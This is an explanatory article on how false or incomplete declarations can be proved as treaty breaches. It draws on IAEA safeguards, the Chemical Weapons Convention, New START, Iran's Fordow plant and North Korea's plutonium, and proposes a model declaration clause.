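# False declarations as provable breaches of a treaty, from arms inspections to AI training

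## Why a false report can be easier to prove than the act it hides

Many international agreements combine a prohibition with a duty to report. A state that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without nuclear weapons promises not to build any, and it must also tell inspectors what nuclear material it holds and where. A state can break the reporting promise without building a weapon, and inspectors can sometimes prove that a report is false when they have little hope of proving that the state built a weapon. Domestic prosecutors have long relied on this difference in what they can prove, and a treaty limiting the training of AI models could also combine its limits with a duty to report.

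Suppose a treaty forbids a state from making a certain poison and requires it to list every site that handles the poison. Inspectors swab a warehouse that is not on the list, and a laboratory finds traces of the poison in the dust. The traces don't show whether workers made the poison there, stored a few drums of it, or washed out a truck that had carried it, so a charge of production would probably fail. But the state had to list the warehouse in any of these cases, so its list is false.

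The ban on making the poison is the *substantive obligation*, the rule about conduct itself. The order to list the sites is a *declaration duty*, an obligation to report specified facts fully and by a deadline. The laboratory result gives the inspectors a *discrepancy*, a mismatch between what the state declared and what other evidence shows. If the discrepancy remains after checking, the list is a *false declaration*, a required report that states something untrue or omits something it had to contain, whether or not anybody meant to deceive.

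A declaration must be *correct*, meaning that what it states is true, and *complete*, meaning that it omits nothing it had to state. If every warehouse on a list is real but a required one is missing, the list is correct but incomplete.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, runs the best-developed system of this kind. States report their nuclear material and facilities to the agency, and its inspectors check the reports through accounting, measurements and visits. This system is called *safeguards*, and its main purpose is to detect diversion, the use of nuclear material for weapons. In the early decades, inspectors concentrated on the material that states had declared. After they discovered undeclared material and activities in some countries, the agency began a programme in 1993 to check that declarations were complete as well as correct (IAEA,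 *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022).

### What each charge requires

The two charges against the poison-making state call for different evidence.

| What inspectors have to show | "The state made the poison" | "The list of sites was false" |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Someone produced the poison | Someone handled the poison at an unlisted site |
| Purpose | The work served a forbidden end, if the ban turns on purpose | Nothing |
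| Quantity | Enough to rule out contamination or a permitted sample | Any amount that the duty covers, perhaps a trace |
| Responsibility | The state ordered the work or answers for the people who did it | The state submitted the list |
| Text | The wording of the ban | The wording of the duty and of the list |

Responsibility is much easier to establish for a false declaration than for a hidden workshop. When inspectors find a workshop, the government can blame a rogue scientist or a previous regime, and the inspectors then have to trace orders and money. A declaration is the government's own document, so nobody has to investigate who filed it. The officials who signed it may not have known about the workshop, which affects how seriously other states should take the omission.

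Quantity matters nearly as much. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might make a nuclear explosive: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A few particles on a swab can't show that a state had that much material, but they may be enough to show that uranium was present at a place where the state said there was none.

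A list that has to be complete implies that there are no other sites. Completeness is hard to certify because inspectors would have to rule out sites everywhere else in the country, but they can disprove it by finding one undeclared site.

Treaty drafters have also made the hidden act itself easier to establish. Carlson (2022) writes in *IAEA safeguards* that the negotiators of the model NPT safeguards agreement, published in 1972, doubted that inspectors would ever find an actual bomb, so they wrote that safeguards should detect diversion to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". Under that wording, the IAEA does not have to prove what the missing material was for, but it still has a burden of proof. Carlson thinks the usual standard in international fact-finding applies, the balance of probabilities, and that the agency cannot infer a guilty purpose just because the purpose is unknown.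 If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the agency has to investigate it.

A failure to declare nuclear material is a breach in its own right. In Carlson's account, it also creates a starting presumption that the omission may be part of a plan to divert the material, and the state then has to satisfy the agency that it is not.

### Where the logic stops

Leaving a fact out of a report is a breach only if the duty to report covered that fact. Under a standard NPT safeguards agreement, for instance, safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing. An additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that many states have accepted, does require information about uranium mines. An unreported mine is therefore an omission in a state with the protocol, but quite possibly not in a state without it. Timing matters too. If the last drum left the warehouse before the duty began,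 the list may be complete, unless the treaty also covers past sites. The nuclear rules close part of this gap, since the IAEA's definition of an undeclared facility includes plants that are shut down or still under construction.

The contradicting evidence also has to be sound, because one good fact is enough to refute a list, and the case then depends heavily on that fact. Traces can travel on second-hand equipment or clothing, samples can get mixed up, and a satellite image of a building doesn't show what happens inside.

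Proving that a list is false does not prove production. States also leave things out for mundane reasons, and Carlson mentions misunderstanding, miscommunication and weak domestic regulation, sometimes because the national authority lacks trained staff or independence from the people it regulates. How strongly an omission suggests the forbidden act depends on what is missing. A forgotten batch of natural uranium in a university laboratory suggests little. But if a state fails to declare an enrichment plant, which can concentrate uranium to weapons grade, Carlson expects the IAEA's governing body to conclude that diversion is the most likely explanation.

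### Breach, material breach and non-compliance

Any failure to do what a treaty requires is a breach. Most breaches entitle the other parties to complain and demand a remedy, but not to abandon the treaty. That requires a *material breach*, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to achieving the treaty's object or purpose (FCDO, 1980).

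The consequences of a material breach depend on the number of parties. If a treaty has two, a material breach by one lets the other invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. If it has more, the other parties can do the same by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Under some treaties, a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, and any of them may then suspend its own performance. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), from which Article 60 grew, gave disarmament treaties as the example. If one state starts to arm, its neighbour cannot protect itself while still bound to the other parties not to arm.

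The commission's commentary suggests that even a reporting rule can be "essential". Its members rejected the word "fundamental" because it might have confined the right to provisions touching a treaty's central purposes. They thought ancillary provisions could also matter greatly to a party's decision to join. A declaration duty fits that description well, since few states would give up a weapon based only on a rival's unchecked promise. However, the definition depends on the importance of the provision and doesn't mention the size of the violation, and lawyers disagree about whether a trivial lapse under an essential provision qualifies. The commission itself was unanimous that only serious breaches should let a party out of the treaty. The United Nations Security Council has used the phrase "material breach" of Iraq, whose declarations were part of the dispute.

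Even a material breach does not end a treaty by itself. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend or terminate it must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If any party objects, they all must seek a peaceful settlement. The International Law Commission wanted these steps because governments had often alleged violations mainly as a pretext for dropping treaties they had come to dislike.

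The nuclear system's own term is *non-compliance*, and the procedure for handling it is clearer than its meaning. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it, and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

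Deciding what counts as non-compliance is difficult. The IAEA glossary, which has no legal force, defines it as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, which on its face could include submitting a form late. Carlson argues for a much narrower definition, equivalent to a material breach, on the ground that nobody would send a trivial matter to the Security Council. Carlson counts only six states found in non-compliance up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The IAEA Board has since made a new finding against Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and in September 2026 it asked for that case to go to the Security Council (Al-Monitor, 2026).

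South Korea and Egypt are not on the list. South Korea had failed to report laboratory experiments in uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. Egypt had failed to report uranium metal, fuel rods, irradiation experiments and the design of a pilot plant. The Board discussed South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005, expressed concern and made no formal finding against either. Carlson sees signs of poor regulation in both cases. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that a failure to declare nuclear material is never a small technical slip, and that a long-running or deliberately concealed failure must count as non-compliance. Goldschmidt also argues that political considerations played some part in South Korea avoiding a formal finding. The omissions were well established, and the two accounts differ mainly over what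 the Board should have inferred from them.

### The same design in domestic law

Travellers may legally carry any amount of cash into or out of the United States, but they must report amounts over $10,000. Customs officers who find undeclared cash can prove a violation with the cash and the missing or false report, without showing that the money came from drugs. A criminal conviction also requires evidence that the traveller knew of the duty to report.

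The Supreme Court case *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) shows both the reach of such a rule and a limit on it. Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 after telling an inspector that he and his wife had $15,000 between them. The money was lawful, but he was still guilty of failing to report it. The court held that taking all the money would be grossly disproportionate, because his only offence was not reporting it.

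A broader federal offence covers people who knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the government on a matter within its authority. The businesswoman Martha Stewart was investigated for possible insider trading and never tried for it, but a jury convicted her of lying to investigators and obstructing justice. Offences of this kind require a guilty mind, but a treaty's declaration duty usually does not, so a state can breach it by accident.

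Reporting duties also apply to people whose honest answer would incriminate them. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a bootlegger, Manley Sullivan, could not refuse to file a tax return on the ground that all his income came from crime. Similarly, a state with a secret weapons site must either declare it and invite inspection, or omit it and commit a second breach.

Four years after the Sullivan ruling, federal prosecutors used the tax laws against the Chicago gangster Al Capone, whose killings and illegal breweries were widely known but very hard to prove in court. The case gave its name to this style of prosecution and to a lasting complaint about it. If officials can suspect one crime and charge another, they can pick a target first and then look for an offence, and a determined prosecutor could find one in almost anyone's record.

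The usual defence is that the lesser offence is a real one. Capone did owe the taxes, and being a murderer should not have exempted him from paying. Richman and Stuntz (2005), in *Al Capone's Revenge*, largely accept this argument on the question of fairness to the defendant. They point out that governments cannot prosecute every tax cheat or liar, and that charging people already suspected of something worse saves money and lowers the risk of punishing the harmless.

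Richman and Stuntz object that convicting suspects of a lesser crime that is easier to prove harms people other than the defendant. The public learns from a murder conviction that a murder happened, who did it and that the police solved it, but learns none of this from a tax conviction. Criminals also learn an odd lesson, which in Capone's case was roughly to stay out of the newspapers and at least pretend to pay their taxes. Richman and Stuntz saw this harm in American terrorism cases after 2001, when the Justice Department convicted suspects of immigration and similar offences and then could not show the public that it had caught any terrorists.

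Part of this also applies to treaties. A finding that a state's list was incomplete leaves outsiders unsure whether the state was building a weapon, and another government might conclude that it needs better paperwork. The unfairness complaint is weaker for treaties, because the duty to declare exists to help enforce the ban. Tax returns are designed to raise revenue rather than to expose breweries, whereas lists of nuclear sites exist so that inspectors can look for weapons work. A state that leaves out a site has damaged the check that the other parties relied on.

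The charge of selective enforcement is harder to answer. Goldschmidt notes that Iran has tried to exploit the inconsistency between its treatment and that of other states, including South Korea and Egypt. He proposes making a finding of non-compliance nearly automatic while letting the consequences vary. Any special report on a particular state would count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General specified otherwise in it. The Board could then soften the consequences, as it did in 2004 when it reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" after Libya had given up its weapons programme.

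## Writing a duty whose breach can be shown

Whether inspectors can prove a declaration false depends heavily on how negotiators worded the duty to declare. If the wording is loose, a state can plausibly reply, for example, that the stock was too small to count or that the deadline had not yet come. Drafters can prevent most of these replies by specifying seven points: what states must declare, above what amount, by what date, how often they must update it, who signs, how they correct mistakes, and whether a false declaration is itself a breach.

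Three texts handle these points differently. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for safeguards agreements under the NPT. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 until it expired in February 2026.

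### What states declare, and above what amount

Holdings and places are easier to check than activities or plans. A state has more room to dispute whether an experiment was "weapons-related" than whether a bunker stands at given coordinates. Under *Article III* of the CWC, a state must declare whether it owns or possesses any chemical weapons, and whether there are any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. If so, it must give their precise location and total quantity, along with a detailed inventory. The convention's annex on verification, under the heading *A. Declarations*, specifies "precise location" as the name of each storage facility, its geographical coordinates and a site diagram showing the bunkers.

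Even states that have no such weapons must answer the opening question, which asks whether they have any. A state that hides a stockpile therefore has to answer with a false "no" in writing, and cannot stay silent and later claim that it was never asked. The duty covers weapons under the state's "jurisdiction or control", so the state also cannot leave out weapons on its territory because they belong to somebody else.

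INFCIRC/153 covers nuclear material once it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The state must supply design information for each facility, including the facility's purpose, capacity and location and how material flows through it. The forms are highly itemised. For example, *Research and Power Reactors* has numbered entries for the coolant, the moderator and the enrichment of the fresh fuel. An inspector can point to a wrong entry on such a form much more easily than to an error in a general description of a nuclear programme.

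The more a duty requires a state to declare, the more chances there are for other evidence to contradict a false declaration. That was part of the reasoning behind the additional protocol, whose model text the IAEA Board approved in 1997. The protocol requires an "expanded declaration", which the IAEA describes as covering all aspects of a state's nuclear fuel cycle. But broader declarations expose more commercial and military secrets, and INFCIRC/153 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. They also contain more honest mistakes, which make it easier to pass off a deliberate omission as a clerical error.

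The next choice is the threshold. A high threshold spares small laboratories the paperwork, but a trace then no longer proves an omission. With no threshold, every university with a jar of uranium salts has to report. The drafters of INFCIRC/153 found a neat way between the two. The duty covers small quantities, but a state can ask the IAEA to exempt them, up to a national ceiling. For plutonium and enriched uranium together, the ceiling is one kilogram, calculated as follows:

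- Plutonium counts at its full weight.
- Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment.
- Uranium enriched above the natural level but below 20% counts at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment.

A state could use up the allowance with 1 kilogram of plutonium, 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, or 80 kilograms enriched to 5% (80 × 5 × 0.05² = 1). More importantly, the state has to ask for the exemption. A government caught with 300 grams of undeclared plutonium cannot argue that the amount fell below the limit, because it never requested the exemption.

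New START's negotiators also had to decide how many warheads to count for each bomber. According to the US State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, neither side routinely kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The treaty instead counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. This was a poor estimate of what the bombers could deliver, but the other side could check it by counting aircraft.

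### Dates and updates

A deadline should specify both when the report is due and which day it describes. Under INFCIRC/153, a state's initial report must show all its nuclear material as of the last day of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and is due within 30 days of that date. If an agreement takes effect on 10 March, the report describes 31 March and is due by 30 April. Inspectors then know which day's stock to compare with the records. The CWC allows 30 days from entry into force. New START gave the two governments 45 days to exchange their first databases, according to an official notice that Defence IQ republished as *Arms Control and International Security*.

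Short deadlines commit a government to an account before inspectors arrive and before it learns what they know. They can also put honest governments with poor archives in breach, especially if the duty covers past activities. Some CWC declarations must cover activities back to 1 January 1946. Such a duty covers a warehouse emptied the week before the treaty took effect, but it also asks officials about events that nobody in the ministry remembers.

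After the first report, the drafter can require updates at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. INFCIRC/153 mostly relies on monthly reporting. A state must report changes in its stock within 30 days after the end of the month in which they "occurred or were established", so it can report a 1 March transfer as late as 30 April without breach. The words "or were established" allow further delay, because the state can say that it discovered the change late. After physically counting its stock, the state has 30 days to send a *material balance* report, which compares the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock to show how much is unaccounted for. If a loss may exceed an agreed limit, the state must send a special report without delay.

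New START required much faster notice. When a side took a missile out of its launcher, even for maintenance, it had to notify the other within five days. It had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory. A new weapon began to count under the treaty when something happened that a satellite might see: the first closing of a silo door, the launch of a submarine, or the first appearance of a bomber outside its assembly building. The other side's analysts knew from an advance notice when to look, and if a missile appeared without one, they could date the discrepancy.

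With event-based notices, a missing notice looks the same as a month with nothing to report. Full declarations at regular intervals help, because a state that hides something must then repeat the falsehood each time. According to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, New START required both notifications and twice-yearly data exchanges, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

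In early 2023, before New START ended, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty and stopped providing data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that the US government found Russia in non-compliance with the treaty. The government also judged that Russia had done nothing large-scale above the warhead limit, but that it "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during 2024. Anyone could see that the reports had stopped, but the number of warheads had to be estimated from intelligence.

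New START expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). That promise includes no duty to report, so neither government can catch the other in a false report. In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

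### Signatures, corrections and consequences

INFCIRC/153 puts the duty to report on the state, which must keep national accounts of nuclear material for the IAEA to verify. Plant operators know most about what is in their plants, but if they reported directly to inspectors, the government could disown a false report as the company's. States under the CWC also work through a national authority. When India prepared its legislation, the government proposed that this authority collect data and check declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, according to the text on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. A drafter can also require a named government official to certify that a search took place. That official then has a personal reason to ask awkward questions before signing, and investigators have someone to interview.

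Any large inventory will contain mistakes, so the treaty text needs a way to correct them. Under INFCIRC/153, a state bases its reports on the data available on the reporting date and may correct them later "as required". No deadline applies, and the rule treats a state that finds its own error the same as one that files a correction after inspectors have found a missing drum. This encourages candour, but it also lets a cheating state wait to see what inspectors find and then amend its report to match. A cut-off would help, so that corrections count in the state's favour only if it files them before inspectors raise the matter.

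The last choice is whether to write down that a false declaration is a breach. INFCIRC/153 does not say this. Under its paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, it "may" report the matter, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A false report contributes to the Board's judgement but does not decide it. The Security Council was more explicit with Iraq in paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, which linked false statements and omissions to a further material breach.

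If a treaty expressly says that a false declaration is a breach, the other parties do not have to argue about whether reporting was only a formality. But governments fear their own clerical errors, so they may refuse to sign, or may sign and then press inspectors to overlook small discrepancies because a breach is such a serious charge. A treaty can meet most of this objection by calling every false declaration a breach but only certain ones a material breach.

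### Code 3.1 and the plant at Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, about 20 kilometres north of Qom. Whether Iran had broken a reporting duty by not disclosing the plant earlier depended on Code 3.1, a single line in a technical document.

INFCIRC/153 is vague about when a state must report a new plant. It requires design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" and leaves the exact time limit to the *Subsidiary Arrangements*, a detailed document that the IAEA and the state agree on. The original Code 3.1 of that document normally required a state to report a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, which left the IAEA too little time to plan its safeguards. In 1992 the Board changed the standard text so that a state must provide preliminary information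 as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever is earlier.

Iran accepted the modified code in a letter of 26 February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its first secret enrichment plant, at Natanz. On 29 March 2007 Iran wrote that it was going back to the old version. The IAEA replied the next day that Iran could not do this alone.

Iran's account of Fordow appears in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), a report to the Board. Iran said it had prepared protected sites for various organisations because of threats of military attack, and that its atomic energy organisation received Fordow in the second half of 2007 as a backup for Natanz. Construction of the enrichment plant then began, with operation planned for 2011. Inspectors who visited in late October 2009 found the plant at an advanced stage of construction. It was meant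 for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but contained none yet, and Iran said no nuclear material had entered.

The IAEA had doubts about these dates. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments alleged that design work on the plant had also begun in 2006, before Iran's letter about the code. The legal result depends on both the date of the decision and the version of the code:

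| When Iran decided to build | If the modified code still applied | If Iran validly returned to the old code in March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2007, as Iran said | Breach: Iran reported the plant at least 20 months late | No breach, if no nuclear material was due before 20 March 2010 |
| Before 29 March 2007, as the United States claimed | Breach | Breach, because the modified code applied on the day of the decision |

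The date in the top right corner is 180 days after Iran's letter. By Iran's own timetable, operation would begin in 2011, so the letter came well before the old code's deadline. Iran could therefore say, as it did, that it sent the letter out of a wish to cooperate rather than a legal obligation.

Iran's main argument for reversing the change to its Subsidiary Arrangements was that its parliament, the Majlis, had never ratified it. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, replied that the Majlis had not ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran regularly agreed to change them without asking the Majlis. The IAEA relied on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement. The model for that article provides for changes "by agreement between the Agency and the State", and Iran's agreement has no mechanism for suspending a provision.

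Others defended Iran's reading on different grounds. Mercille (2009) posted a blog article arguing that a ban on unilateral *modification* leaves a state free to *withdraw* from a provision, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal from clauses that are separable from the rest. This misreads the convention, because separability limits what a state may do once it has a legal ground for leaving but doesn't supply that ground. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) reports a more serious doubt from Dan Joyner, an international lawyer who concluded that Subsidiary Arrangements may have no legal force.

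The IAEA has the stronger argument. A time limit that one side can drop by letter would be useless, and the main agreement leaves the time limit to the Subsidiary Arrangements. The agency also based its finding on Iran's own letter, so it did not need to win the argument over the satellite images. Even if Iran made the decision in the second half of 2007, as it said in the letter, its silence until September 2009 was inconsistent with the modified code.

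But winning the argument over the code did not settle how serious the breach was. Six months before Fordow came to light, a member of the Board had asked for a legal view of Iran's refusal to apply the modified code to two other plants. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) found the refusal inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but found it "difficult to conclude" that Iran had breached the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement's phrase "as early as possible" was broad, and the IAEA had accepted the old 180-day rule as satisfying it for some 22 years, so it could hardly now call the same practice a violation.

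So the drafting failed in two places. The treaty-level text was loose enough to fit both versions of the code, and the precise deadline sat in a lower-level document whose legal weight a state could dispute. In June 2025 the Board still had to insist, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the modified code bound Iran. The Board also found Iran non-compliant in that resolution, but on grounds other than the code.

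The modified code also has a weakness, because the duty to declare begins with a decision, which leaves no physical trace. Digging at Fordow in 2006 shows that construction was under way, but it also fits Iran's account that the site began as a general-purpose shelter and was later handed to the nuclear organisation. Iran happened to volunteer a decision date that was already damaging. A more careful government would have claimed a much more recent one.

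### A model clause

The clause below is an invented example for the imaginary ban on making a poison. The "Inspectorate" is the body that checks the declarations.

> 1. Each Party shall declare every place under its jurisdiction or control where anyone makes, stores or handles the poison, and shall give the coordinates of each place and the quantity there. A Party with no such place shall declare that it has none.
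> 2. Paragraph 1 applies to any quantity. The Inspectorate may exempt a place if the Party asks before the declaration is due.
> 3. The first declaration is due 30 days after this Treaty enters into force for the Party. It shall describe the position on the day of entry into force and list every place where such work has occurred since 1 January 2015.
> 4. A Party shall declare a new place within 14 days after it approves funds, signs a contract, or starts to build or convert the premises, whichever comes first. It shall report other changes within 30 days and submit a full declaration every January.
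> 5. The head of the national authority shall sign each declaration and describe the search behind it. The declaration binds the Party.
> 6. A Party that finds an error shall correct it within 14 days. The correction cures the breach if the Inspectorate receives it before raising the matter in writing.
> 7. An untrue statement in a declaration, or an omission from it, is a breach of this Treaty, whatever its cause and whether or not the Party made the poison. The breach is material if the Party knew of the untrue statement or omission, or if the statement or omission concerns a place equipped to make the poison.
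> 8. These time limits are part of this Treaty. No Party alone may change or suspend them.

Paragraph 1 follows the CWC in requiring every state to answer, so a state that wants to keep a site hidden has to make a false statement. Paragraph 2 sets no minimum quantity, so traces can be enough to show an omission. A hospital that needs a few milligrams can get an exemption, but its government has to ask first. The fixed date and look-back period in paragraph 3 prevent a state from avoiding the declaration by emptying a warehouse just before the treaty begins.

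Paragraph 4 replaces the decision in Code 3.1, which inspectors cannot see, with events that leave documents or physical traces. It includes the word "convert" because Iran said it had put the Fordow plant into a site prepared for other uses. Budgets and contracts can be secret too, so inspectors may first learn of a new site when trucks appear. The full declaration every January limits how long a state can hide the site without signing a false statement.

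The signature in paragraph 5 stops a government from blaming a contractor, and the description of the search gives inspectors a claim to test when an omission turns up. Paragraph 6 rewards a state for finding its own mistakes. It needs the words "in writing" because otherwise the two sides would argue about whether an informal remark had ended the period for correcting them.

Paragraph 7 separates the reporting breach from the ban and does not require intent for an ordinary breach. A material breach can be established either by intent or by the equipment at the site, which inspectors can photograph. The second route requires no evidence of what any official knew, so a government could be charged with a material breach over a workshop its own ministers had never heard of. Some governments would refuse to sign for that reason.

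Paragraph 8 responds to Iran's letter of March 2007 by putting the time limits inside the treaty, which makes them harder to tighten. The IAEA could tighten Code 3.1 because the time limit sat outside the main agreement, where an exchange of letters was enough to change it. But a state that wants to keep a weak deadline can block an amendment to the treaty.

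## Finding the discrepancy

Even a well-drafted duty to declare helps inspectors only if they can compare the declaration with evidence that the declaring state does not control. The state writes the declaration, keeps the logbooks at its plants and usually chooses which engineers the inspectors meet. If the declaration, the logbooks and the engineers all agree, that may only show that the state's officials prepared well.

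Physical samples are the hardest evidence to alter. Workers can repaint a room and still leave particles behind, as inspectors found with uranium in Iran. But a clean sample doesn't confirm a declaration. In September 1991 United Nations inspectors took samples from equipment at Al Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological warfare agents, and an outside laboratory found no such agents in them. Iraq had cleaned its production sites, removed documents and prepared cover stories before the first biological inspectors arrived, according to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that took over the Iraqi inspections in 1999.

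Foreign suppliers and customs offices keep records outside the state's control. These records show what a country bought but not what it did with the goods, and buyers sometimes lie to suppliers. UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, reported one such lie (United Nations, 1995). Iraq ordered a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, for Al Hakam but named a different site and organisation on the certificate.

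Satellites photograph the same places year after year, so an analyst can look up how a site appeared before anyone tried to hide it. Witnesses are less dependable. Officials who give interviews still have to live under the government they are discussing, and defectors may exaggerate what they know. Tips from foreign intelligence agencies can also be wrong. UNMOVIC reported that none of the sites inspectors visited in Iraq on such tips belonged to the biological programme, and that inspectors received no tips about Al Hakam or two other production sites.

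### The material balance

When a declaration concerns a material that people can weigh or measure, inspectors can also check it with arithmetic:

> unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be present according to the books. The closing stock is the amount staff measure. Where staff can count separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies or, in principle, AI chips, the difference between the two should be zero. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted For* treats a nonzero difference for such items as a problem to investigate, perhaps an accounting mistake.

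In plants that process liquids and powders, the measured amount of material almost never matches the records exactly. Some material sticks to pipes, and every scale and chemical test has some error. British Nuclear Fuels, which ran Britain's plutonium plants, had to explain its yearly figures to a worried public. In a statement reported by the news site edie, the company said that some years showed gains and others losses, and that gold refiners also never recover exactly the amount they estimated was in the ore.

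A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. A hypothetical plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and measures 560 at the end. According to its books, it should have 600 kilograms, so 40 are unaccounted for, which is five times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

It may also be nothing. Suppose the plant measures its additions and removals to within 0.7% and its stocks to within 2%. These are standard errors, which means that about two-thirds of measurements fall within them. In kilograms, they come to 56 for additions, 55 for removals, 10 for the opening stock and 11 for the closing stock. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

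> √(56² + 55² + 10² + 11²) ≈ 80 kilograms

An error of 80 kilograms is 1% of the plutonium passing through the plant in a year, and equals ten significant quantities. Even if no plutonium were diverted, a plant with this error would show an apparent loss of 40 kilograms or more in about three years out of ten.

Inspectors therefore have to choose a threshold above which they treat a loss as suspicious. If they set it low, they accuse honest operators, and if they set it high, they miss thefts. With normally distributed errors, the choices for this plant are as follows:

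| Inspectors raise an alarm above | Chance of a false alarm in an honest year | Chance of catching a diversion of 8 kg | Chance of catching a diversion of 80 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 46% | 50% | 82% |
| 80 kg | 16% | 18% | 50% |
| 132 kg | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| 186 kg | 1% | 1% | 9% |

With the threshold at 132 kilograms, inspectors are barely more likely to raise an alarm in a year when 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for a bomb, is diverted than in a year when none is. They have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if it reaches about 263 kilograms. To detect 8 kilograms with the same reliability while falsely accusing honest operators only 5% of the time, they would have to cut the standard error from 80 kilograms to about 2.4, or 0.03% of the yearly flow.

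Closing the balance more often helps somewhat. If the plant closed it every month and kept the error at 1% of that month's flow, the standard error would fall to about 7 kilograms. Inspectors who accepted a 5% false alarm rate each month would have a 33% chance of catching someone who took 8 kilograms in a single month. But twelve tests a year would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time at a plant where nothing was missing. A thief who spread the 8 kilograms over a year would take less than 700 grams a month, too little to distinguish from measurement error. Some errors also don't average out over the months, because a scale that reads slightly high in January probably still does in June.

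Some critics think even 8 kilograms is too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would make the plutonium figure about 1 kilogram, far below the error in the example. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues for forbidding commercial reprocessing and large-scale enrichment unless there are highly credible assurances about diversion.

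The balance also covers only declared plants, and most of its numbers come from the operator, so inspectors repeat some of the measurements and look for differences. At a large plant, a gap in the balance is weak evidence of a false declaration unless the gap is very large or other evidence supports the same conclusion. In North Korea, inspectors learned more from analysing the plutonium's composition than from trying to weigh it.

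### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. It submitted its initial report on 4 May, well before the deadline. The report listed a nearly finished plant at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. North Korea called it the Radiochemical Laboratory, but the IAEA regarded it as a reprocessing plant. North Korea declared that the plant had separated plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from a small reactor nearby. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, put the declared amount at about 90 grams, recovered from rods that had held about 130 grams of plutonium. The rest had gone into waste or stayed in the equipment. North Korean officials also told the IAEA that scientists had separated a few grams from a research reactor's fuel in the 1970s.

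Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes (sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium) and took samples of the product and the waste. The operators had not prepared a way to sample the most radioactive waste, so they had to improvise one. The samples went to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and to affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States.

One set of tests dated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemists remove the americium when they purify plutonium, and it then starts to build up again. If none is present at the start, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after *t* years is roughly

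> 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

which gives 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A laboratory can therefore work out when someone last purified the material, without seeing a logbook. The results suggested separate rounds of work in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

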